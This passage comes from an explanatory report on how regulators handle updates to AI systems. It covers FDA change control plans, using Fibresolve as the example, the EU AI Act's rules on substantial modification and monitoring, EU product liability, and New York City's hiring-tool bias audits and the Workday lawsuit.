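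The study provides little evidence about bias because about 86% of the patients were white. Only around 43 were not, and perhaps a dozen of those had IPF. The researchers present their subgroup results as exploratory. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases, so adding lung capacity as an input did not help to find early disease.

Joshua Reicher, Imvaria's chief executive, is one of the paper's five authors, and the full design of the model is proprietary. The company built the update, ran the test and judged the result, which is how these plans normally work. None of this makes the figures wrong, and publishing the comparison gave outsiders more to check than they usually get.

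### Using the same test twice

Reusing the 300 patients saved Imvaria the cost of a new clinical study. The company kept their data out of training, so the model could not have memorised it. But developers may still learn from each round of results which changes suit those particular patients, so that later versions score better on the test than they would on other patients. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) describes this risk and designs approval procedures to limit it, treating the whole series of updates as one testing problem with a single cap on the chance of approving a bad update.

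Even without such learning, repeated testing makes it more likely that an unacceptable update will pass by luck. Suppose a company tries 10 unacceptable updates, each with a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests on the same patients are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but it would still be well above 5%.

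Reusing the test data once is a minor weakness, and the paper acknowledges that doing so is not a new external validation. If the company were still reusing the data by a fifth or sixth version, the weakness would be serious. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent the resulting bias. Even if the company guards the old scans carefully, they cannot reveal drift.

### How small losses add up

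Version 2 could have caught fewer cases than version 1 and still passed. The lower end of the confidence interval was 4.8 points below the measured difference. If version 2 had caught four fewer patients than version 1, a drop of 4.8 points, an equally wide interval would have extended down to −9.6 points, just inside the margin.

Suppose that happens at every update, and Imvaria compares each version only with the one before.

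| Version | IPF cases caught, of 83 | Sensitivity | Lower end against previous version | Lower end against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 41.0% | | |
| 2 | 30 | 36.1% | −9.6 (pass) | −9.6 (pass) |
| 3 | 26 | 31.3% | −9.6 (pass) | −14.4 (fail) |
| 4 | 22 | 26.5% | −9.6 (pass) | −19.3 (fail) |
| 5 | 18 | 21.7% | −9.6 (pass) | −24.1 (fail) |

Each update passes when compared with the version before it, but version 5 misses almost half the cases that version 1 caught. Comparing each update with version 1 would have stopped the decline at version 3.

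Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. One simple policy they considered compares each update with the first approved model, and another compares it with the current one. Neither policy guarantees a limit on errors over a long series of tests, and bio-creep occurred regularly under policies without such a guarantee.

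Comparing each update only with the first version can allow later improvements to be lost. If version 2 reached a sensitivity of 55% and version 3 fell back to 40%, version 3 would look almost as good as version 1, even though patients had lost the whole gain. Feng and colleagues therefore designed policies that limit bad approvals across the entire series, partly by treating the permitted error as a budget that tests draw on. In their simulations, these policies controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates. The simulations assumed an unchanging patient population and fresh test data, but Fibresolve reuses scans and so does not meet the second condition. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the harder problem of approving updates while the population changes.

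The FDA's guidance recommends testing each update against both the original device and the latest version. Fibresolve's public summary mentions only the "prior version". For version 2, the prior version was the original device, but from version 3 onwards the difference will matter. According to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, the plan also requires each update to meet the endpoints set for the original device. They tested version 2 against thresholds of 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which do not change between versions. The imaginary version 2 in the table would probably have failed, because a model with a true sensitivity of only 30% would catch 30 or more of 83 patients about one time in seven.

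Section 515C also limits gradual change from one product to the next. A company that seeks clearance for a new device because it resembles an existing one must compare it with the version of the existing device that the FDA reviewed, not a version since changed under a plan. Once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application, companies can use that version for the comparison.

### Few plans, and few recalls blamed on updates

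Most makers have not adopted these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had one. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 72% of the 43 disclosed all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. About a quarter disclosed no notification plan. Among those that disclosed one, 70% relied on changes to labels or instructions, which a busy doctor could easily miss, and only 30% relied on contacting users directly.

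*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher rate for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The samples differ, but plans are uncommon in both. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and think makers face unidentified barriers.

Recalls offer some evidence of what goes wrong after release. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices and found that makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half of those within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one, but the link between studies and recalls was much less certain once the researchers accounted for other differences between devices. The problems most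 often reported for recalled devices concerned how people used them.

Makers have blamed few recalls on updates. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls and found that makers attributed 68 (42%) to software design and only seven (4%) to software changes or the control of those changes. This may understate the problem, because makers were still investigating another 37, and updates may have introduced some of the design faults. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* cites a study in which about 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early failures suggest weak testing before release more than drift. But a recall begins when somebody notices a fault, and a gradual rise in missed cases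 may go unreported.

Finding that kind of decline takes regular measurement. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), the legal scholar Solaiman reports that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses monitoring plans to detect drift. For Fibresolve, the FDA required a post-market study with version 1. The study must use modern scans of the authorised thickness, and the FDA intends the results to go on the label. Imvaria has since changed the model, so the results will be most useful if they report each version's performance separately.

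## The EU's rules: when an update makes a new product

The FDA's change plans cover only medical devices. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies a similar idea to AI in many other fields. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, and AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples, so the loan model would be high-risk if the bank were in Europe.

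Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must check and document that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on training data, accuracy and human oversight. This is called a conformity assessment. The provider then adds the CE mark found on many European products. These duties do not apply yet, because in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

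### The test for a new system

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. In law, such a change creates a new system, even if the name and most of the code stay the same. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) emphasises that the new system needs its own conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires this even if the current deployer just keeps using the modified system.

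The second assessment may be smaller than the first. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) cites the EU's general guidance on product rules, under which a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on anything the modification did not change. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, and is part of a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Schnurr applies the test to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs.

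| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds analysis of candidates' videos | Probably, unless the original assessment anticipated this |
| The retailer uses the system for applicants to all its jobs | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications, which may shift its performance across groups | Unclear |
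| HR staff change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model, with a large effect on accuracy | Depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it |

In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, was still preparing guidelines on when an update makes a new product.

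The loan model would raise the same doubts. The bank's unplanned switch to after-tax income figures in version 2 probably affects compliance with the accuracy requirement, so it would probably be a substantial modification. The higher cut-off is less clear, and whether the retraining for version 3 counts would depend on what the company had planned. The rise in rents would not count, because the test concerns only changes to the system itself.

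The test could also miss a series of small updates, just as each hypothetical Fibresolve update passed despite the overall decline. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could consider checking periodically whether many minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, though he warns that this would raise compliance costs. The checks seem worth having if they compare the current version with the one originally assessed.

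### Changes planned in advance

Providers can avoid reassessment by planning changes in advance. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, covered in the original assessment and described in the technical documentation. Schnurr explains that a system can keep learning from its users' feedback as long as it stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. A provider that releases separate versions, as Imvaria does, may not need this exception, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned.

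The rules are less clear about what a provider has to foresee. Suppose a provider can promise that a learning system's accuracy will stay above 85%, but cannot predict what the system will learn or which patients its errors will affect. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Commission has not yet addressed whether an unpredictable change within known limits counts as "foreseen".

The EU's exception also leaves more to the provider than the American system, in which the FDA must approve the plan. Outside bodies assess many medical devices in the EU, but among the listed uses they currently assess only biometric systems, according to Regulation 2026/1744. The maker of a hiring or credit-scoring system therefore writes its own plan and judges whether it is good enough. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad assessment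 takes more work at the start but means fewer reassessments later. National authorities can challenge a plan that is too loose, but they would normally see it only after the system was in use.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general chatbot and builds a tool on it to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system, even though the chatbot's technology hasn't changed. He finds it harder to classify a company whose HR staff use a general office assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates.

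Under the EU's rules, a hospital that trained Epic's sepsis model on its own records would probably remain a deployer if Epic had planned for local training in its assessment. Otherwise, the hospital might become the provider of its own copy, and few hospitals have the staff for that role.

Once a deployer has taken over in this way, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Regulation 2026/1744 added detail to this duty. The original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It can now be fined if it does not. It does not have to help if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

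Schnurr finds no direct duty on the deployer to tell the original provider about a modification. The original provider could therefore send out an update tested only on the unmodified system.

### Monitoring, incidents and bias checks

Because the substantial modification test does not catch drift, the Act relies on monitoring to detect it. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers may supply some of these data. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

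Chapter IX of the original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, on the grounds that providers need flexibility to suit the plan to their organisation. The duties of providers of systems for listed uses start three months after that deadline.

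The monitoring rules also lack numerical standards. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) objects that the Act sets no tolerated error rate, no required level of confidence that a system complies, and no period for which that confidence should last. The objection is slightly too strong, because Article 44 limits certificates from outside bodies to five years, or four for listed uses, though a provider that assesses its own system needs no such certificate. The paper proposes attaching a confidence level and an end date to each claim of compliance, and treating any change to a system's recorded configuration as a substantial modification. The end date is a good idea. But treating every change as substantial would give providers a reason to delay useful updates, unless the new check were quick.

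Article 73 requires providers to report to the authorities any serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights. They normally have up to 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 if someone has died. For medical devices, the Act leaves the reporting of injuries to the existing rules on device safety. Like recalls, these reports may not reveal a gradual rise in errors.

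Deployers also have duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and assign competent people to oversee it. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 27 requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. They must update the assessment when they consider that something in it has changed, such as the groups of people affected. A bank that uses credit scoring would therefore have no fixed date for reviewing its assessment, and it might not notice a change that its provider had not mentioned.

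A deployer checking for bias may need data on ethnicity, health or religion, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. Regulation 2026/1744 moved this rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, and to providers of other AI systems and models. The stated reason is that deployers' actions can cause bias too. The use must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate. The rule does not require deployers to check for bias.

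Two of the conditions make repeated monitoring harder. The user must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so it may have to collect the data again to check the next version. It also must not pass the data to others. A hospital that found its diagnostic system performing worse for one ethnic group could tell the provider, but under this rule it could not send the underlying records, which the provider might need to fix the fault.

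### An update the doctor does not know about

Ferrario and Hatherley describe a hypothetical case in which an update triggers no reassessment but leaves a doctor uninformed. A system in an emergency department analyses brain scans and details such as the patient's age and stroke score. It recommends treating the patient there, transferring them to a specialist stroke centre, or monitoring them. Doctors must act quickly, so over eight months they have learned from experience when to trust it.

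New firmware on the hospital's CT scanners then alters the scans. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts a threshold. Overall performance improves slightly, and the system stays within the limits of its original assessment. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often. Four days later, a registrar (a doctor in specialist training) who is unaware of this keeps a patient under observation instead of sending them to the stroke centre, and the patient gets worse.

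The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived. Neither can show that the registrar knew about the change. The Act requires the instructions for use to describe planned changes, so the hospital may have known that the system would be retrained at some point, but the registrar needed to know that this had just happened and which patients it affected. The example shows how update opacity can leave nobody clearly answerable, though it doesn't establish that the update caused the mistake.

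Under Ferrario and Hatherley's remedy, the provider decides before release which aspects of the system to measure and how, and divides the possible results into a few levels. Their simplest example uses only accuracy, with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.95 to 0.92 leaves the system at the top level, but a fall to 0.89 moves it down a level, and the provider must then consider steps such as correcting the fault, returning to the earlier version or carrying out a new assessment.

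A separate rule covers updates that leave the level unchanged:

Disclose the update if Δ(*m*(*t*₀), *m*(*t*ᵢ)) > ε

Here *t*₀ is the time of launch, *t*ᵢ is the time of the update, and Δ is the distance between the two lists of results. The threshold ε is the distance beyond which the provider must inform users. One simple way to calculate the distance is to add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall. With invented figures for the stroke system, the calculation might look like this:

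| Measurement | At launch | After update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all recommendations that are correct | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Share of patients without a stroke whom it would transfer | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Share of patients over 75 whom it would transfer | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

The distance is 0.10. If ε is 0.05, the provider must disclose the update. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a short notice on the triage screen giving the update's date and warning that transfer advice for patients over 75 may differ. A doctor could tap it for details, and auditors would get a fuller record. The hospital would confirm that it had received the information, so a later investigation could establish who knew what.

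If ε is 0.15, the provider doesn't tell the doctors about the update. It also doesn't tell them at 0.05 if it never chose to measure results for patients over 75, because the distance is then only 0.02. The choice of measurements matters as much as the threshold. Ferrario and Hatherley want providers to document and justify both, and to be responsible for each update they decide not to disclose. They suggest that post-market monitoring could review those decisions, but under Article 72 the provider runs that monitoring itself. A provider also has a commercial reason to set ε high, since frequent notices might worry its customers.

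Doctors know better than the provider which changes would affect their decisions, so hospitals should have a say in the measurements and the threshold. A hospital could write both into its contract with the provider. A small hospital might lack the bargaining power to do this, so a standard set by a regulator or medical society would help it more.

The rule has a smaller flaw that is easier to fix. The provider must compare every update with the system at launch, so small changes cannot add up unnoticed. But once the system differs enough from the launch version, even a trivial update triggers another notice. In Ferrario and Hatherley's diagram, the third, fourth and fifth updates all trigger notices. If the provider instead compared each update with the last version it had told users about, it would still catch small changes that add up, but users would get fewer notices.

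Disclosure to the system's own users may still miss some of the people affected. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others, one that advises on anaesthetic doses and one that monitors patients on the ward for complications. The provider of the first system updates it as planned, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now means something slightly different, so the ward system may become worse at detecting complications even though it has not been changed. No single system has undergone a substantial modification. The notice would need to reach the providers of the other two systems as well as the surgeons.

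### Compensation for harm after an update

The AI Act does not give the stroke patient a right to compensation. One way to seek it is through product liability law, which the EU revised in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that first reach the market or enter service from that date. Rules from 1985 still govern older products.

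The directive explicitly covers software. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer, which for an AI system is usually the provider, was careless.

Hilbert's objection, that product liability requires a defect at the time of sale, mostly does not apply to software the manufacturer still controls, which includes software it can still update. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the defect comes from an update, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety, where these were within its control. Courts must also take into account a product's ability to keep learning after release. A provider that lets a model drift until it becomes dangerous may therefore be liable, even though drift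 does not count as a substantial modification under the AI Act. A model is not defective merely because a better version exists.

In the stroke case, the provider could not rely on the system having been safe at launch, because the provider supplied the update. Arguing that the system still met every requirement would help but might not be enough, since a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts consider the product's instructions, so a missing warning about elderly patients could count against the provider. A mistake by the registrar would not reduce what the provider owed the patient, though the provider might recover some of the money from others.

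The patient would still have to show that the update led to the harm, which is difficult with an opaque model. Under the directive, if the claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for each version. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The provider can try to rebut these presumptions.

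A hospital that substantially modified the system outside the provider's control and then put it into service would count as its manufacturer. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not changed. The AI Act's test will often decide whether a modification to an AI system was substantial, so if the result is unclear, it could also be unclear whom a patient should sue. A substantial modification also restarts the 10-year period after which claims normally expire.

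The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so someone who was refused a loan or a job because of a faulty update would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

### Too heavy, or too late

Sources give different dates for the adoption of Regulation 2026/1744 because it passed in stages. The European Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. They signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication. The resulting timetable, with product liability included, is as follows:

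| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 enters into force, with the wider permission to use sensitive data for bias checks |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules begin to cover newly released products |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |
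| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Some systems belong to both groups. The stroke system would probably be a medical device, and emergency patient triage is also on the Annex III list. The regulation requires the provider of such a system to follow the assessment procedure for devices, but does not specify which starting date applies.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the 2026 changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given the EU more time. According to the regulation itself, late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The rules on updates might also lead a provider to leave a known fault unrepaired because the repair would require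 a new assessment. Schnurr warns against reading "substantial modification" so broadly that providers stop improving their systems. Planning repairs in advance and repeating only the relevant tests should reduce this problem, but providers can't plan repairs for unexpected faults.

The case against the delay is that systems released before the new dates can stay outside the high-risk rules for much longer than the 16-month postponement for listed uses, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline can go on selling others of the same type and model without further certification. A company could release a hiring system in November 2027 and sell it to new employers for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it did not significantly change the design.

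This exemption also covers monitoring. The regulation did not postpone the monitoring duty in Article 72, but it did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so the duty has little to apply to until those rules take effect. Older systems with unchanged designs remain exempt after that. If the hiring system drifted, Article 72 would not require the company to find out. If the company found out anyway and redesigned the system to correct the problem, it might become subject to the full set of duties. The exemption therefore discourages repairs, a harm that critics attribute to the Act's burdens.

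Other laws, including those on medical devices, data protection and discrimination, still apply to these systems, but the case against the delay currently has better support. The exemption for older systems is in the Act, whereas nobody can yet measure what reassessment after an update will cost, because no provider has had to do it under the Act. The EU could narrow the gap without bringing the dates forward by applying the monitoring duty to older systems and letting providers correct drift or bias without losing the exemption.

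## Hiring software: New York's yearly bias audits and the suit against Workday

Software that sorts job applications will count as high-risk in the EU from December 2027. New York City has regulated it since July 2023, when the city began to enforce Local Law 144. Employers there may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, but it need not cover age, the subject of a nationwide claim against the software company Workday.

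### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), makes the employer, not the vendor that built the tool, responsible for the audit. A vendor can arrange an audit, but each employer must still make sure a valid audit exists. The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the vendor or the employer.

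*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, explains that the city has power over employers in the city but not over software companies based elsewhere. The audit duty therefore falls on employers, who know less about the model than the companies that make it. Most employers lease these tools, and typically neither they nor their auditors have direct access to the training data.

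The employer must publish a summary on its website. This gives the date of the audit, the date the employer began using the tool, the source of the data and the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. For each group, it also gives the number of applicants, the share selected and the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool decides which of 1,000 applicants get an interview.

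| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| B | 300 | 90 | 30% | 0.75 |
| C | 200 | 76 | 38% | 0.95 |

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median.

US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, so group B's result would be a warning. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, though, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the published figure might help somebody sue under them.

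Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), says the notice informs candidates of a right to opt out. That right is weak because, according to *Null Compliance*, employers need not offer a human alternative unless another law requires one, for instance for a disabled applicant. Other candidates who object to the tool may have to withdraw their applications.

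### Few audits, and little checking

For the paper *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after New York began enforcing its bias audit law. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors is exempt, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Two companies could use the same model and only one would have to audit it. The study introduced the term "null compliance" to describe how an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

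Some employers may also have audits they prefer not to publish. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and the study puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, so a company with bad results might reasonably risk a fine rather than publish them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the bias audit law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP relied on complaints, but DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

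DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out bias audits. The department promised to track complaints, use the city's technical experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had found. In January 2026, DLA Piper predicted more investigations and higher penalties and told employers to prepare for them. Under the department's promises, though, an employer that publishes nothing would still be fairly safe unless an applicant complains.

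### What a yearly audit misses

DCWP's guidance lets an employer rely on an audit for a year from its date, with no exception for updates. If an auditor finishes work in January and the vendor releases a retrained model in February, the January figures can stay on the website for another 11 months, though they describe the old model. Unlike the EU's test for a substantial modification, New York's deadline does not depend on what has changed.

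The next yearly audit may not help much in tracking changes to a tool. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports published by employers and vendors. They could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a successor from 2024. Without version numbers, they found it hard to tell whether a change in a tool's impact ratios came from a new model or from different applicants. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the year before. Some employers or auditors replaced the earlier report with the new one at the same web address.

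Data pooled from several employers can hide a problem even when the model stays the same. In this invented case, two employers use the same tool with different cut-offs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 0.60 |
| Employer 2 | 1,600 of 4,000 (40%) | 1,560 of 4,000 (39%) | 0.98 |
| Both together | 2,000 of 5,000 (40%) | 1,800 of 5,000 (36%) | 0.90 |

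Both employers can publish the 0.90, even though one's own ratio is 0.60. DCWP allows this if the employer gave the auditor its own data or is using the tool for the first time, and the employers need not be hiring for similar jobs. Gerchick and colleagues think the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue probably include results from the same underlying analyses. The same averaging can hide the effect of an update. If the two rows were two versions of a model used in the same year, a yearly audit would report 0.90 without showing that one version's ratio was 0.60.

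Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and DCWP forbids auditors to infer it. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the gap could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of them selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

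Both limits assume that all the applicants whose group is unknown belonged to the group in question. The lower limit also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. Group C in the first example had 200 applicants, 76 of them selected. With 100 more applicants of unknown race, its selection rate could be from 25% to 59%. Dividing by group A's 40% gives an impact ratio between 0.63 and 1.47, so the true ratio could be far from the reported 0.95.

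Calculated this way, the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. The researchers acknowledge that this overstates the uncertainty, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still high for audits that some vendors present as proof of fairness.

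The reported results were mixed. *Null Compliance* found nearly all ratios above 0.8, but 53% of the audits in the later and larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both findings can be true because a single audit contains many ratios. Another 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the scores at random. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process, including the recruiter who reads the scores.

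### Testing every month

Monthly checks would catch the February update sooner, but they would also produce more false alarms, because chance errors build up over repeated tests, as in the example of the company that tries 10 unacceptable updates. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a fair model, twelve independent monthly tests have about a 46% chance of doing so at least once. A vendor could then dismiss a real alarm as a false one.

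The employer could make each test stricter, with a false-alarm chance of about 0.4%, so that the chance across all twelve stays below 5%. But stricter tests take longer to detect real bias, and the twelve tests use up the 5% after a year. Sequential tests avoid this by letting the auditor check the results after every applicant and stop at any time. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) designed one in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* that works like a series of bets.

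An imaginary sceptic starts with $1 and bets that the model favours group A. The auditor takes one applicant from each group at a time and updates the sceptic's wealth:

New wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(*a* − *b*))

Here *a* is 1 if the applicant from group A advanced and 0 if not, *b* is the same for group B, and λ is the size of the bet, which the sceptic must choose before seeing the result. With λ at 0.22, the sceptic gains 22% whenever only the group A applicant advances and loses 22% whenever only the group B applicant does. If both or neither advance, the sceptic's wealth stays the same.

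If the model selects both groups at the same rate, gains and losses are equally likely, and the average wealth of many such sceptics stays at $1 however long they play. At most one in 20 of them can ever reach $20, because otherwise their money alone would push the average above $1. The auditor can therefore raise the alarm when the wealth reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the test runs. For a different false-alarm rate α, the threshold is 1/α.

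The sceptic would typically need about 270 pairs of applicants to reach $20 at the selection rates in the first example, 40% for group A and 30% for group B. A large employer might collect that many in a day and a small one in a year. Real auditors would need somewhat more because they don't know the best bet in advance. Chugg and colleagues' method adjusts the bet in either direction as results come in.

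They also extended the method to cases where the model or the applicants change during the test, and it still worked on real data sets when they retrained the model partway through. Another extension tolerates small gaps, since a test for exact equality will eventually flag even a trivial difference. An auditor could instead start a new bet at each update, but would then have to divide the 5% among the bets. With ten updates, each bet would get 0.5% and have to reach $200.

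The test still requires data on each applicant's group, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing data. An auditor can avoid that problem by sending the model prepared applications. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops a sequential test of this kind, which aims to determine whether the model's unfairness is within a set tolerance in as few queries as possible. It covers auditors who see only the model's decisions and those who also see its confidence scores. The method would suit an outside auditor without access to the employer's records. However, it assumes a fixed model, so every update would require a new audit. The reliability of the results also depends on how closely the prepared applications resemble real ones.

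### The suit against Workday

Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, many of which take job applications through it. Derek Mobley applied for over 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening features and, he says, they all rejected him. He sued Workday rather than the employers for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

His theory is disparate impact, which means a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. He has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity.

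American employment law mostly applies to employers, so Workday argued that it was the wrong defendant. The federal court in northern California dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let an amended one proceed that July. It rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since Workday does not find workers for employers, but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent. The employers had allegedly delegated to Workday their "traditional function" of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview, as quoted in Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. The court reasoned that companies could otherwise escape liability for hiring decisions by delegating them.

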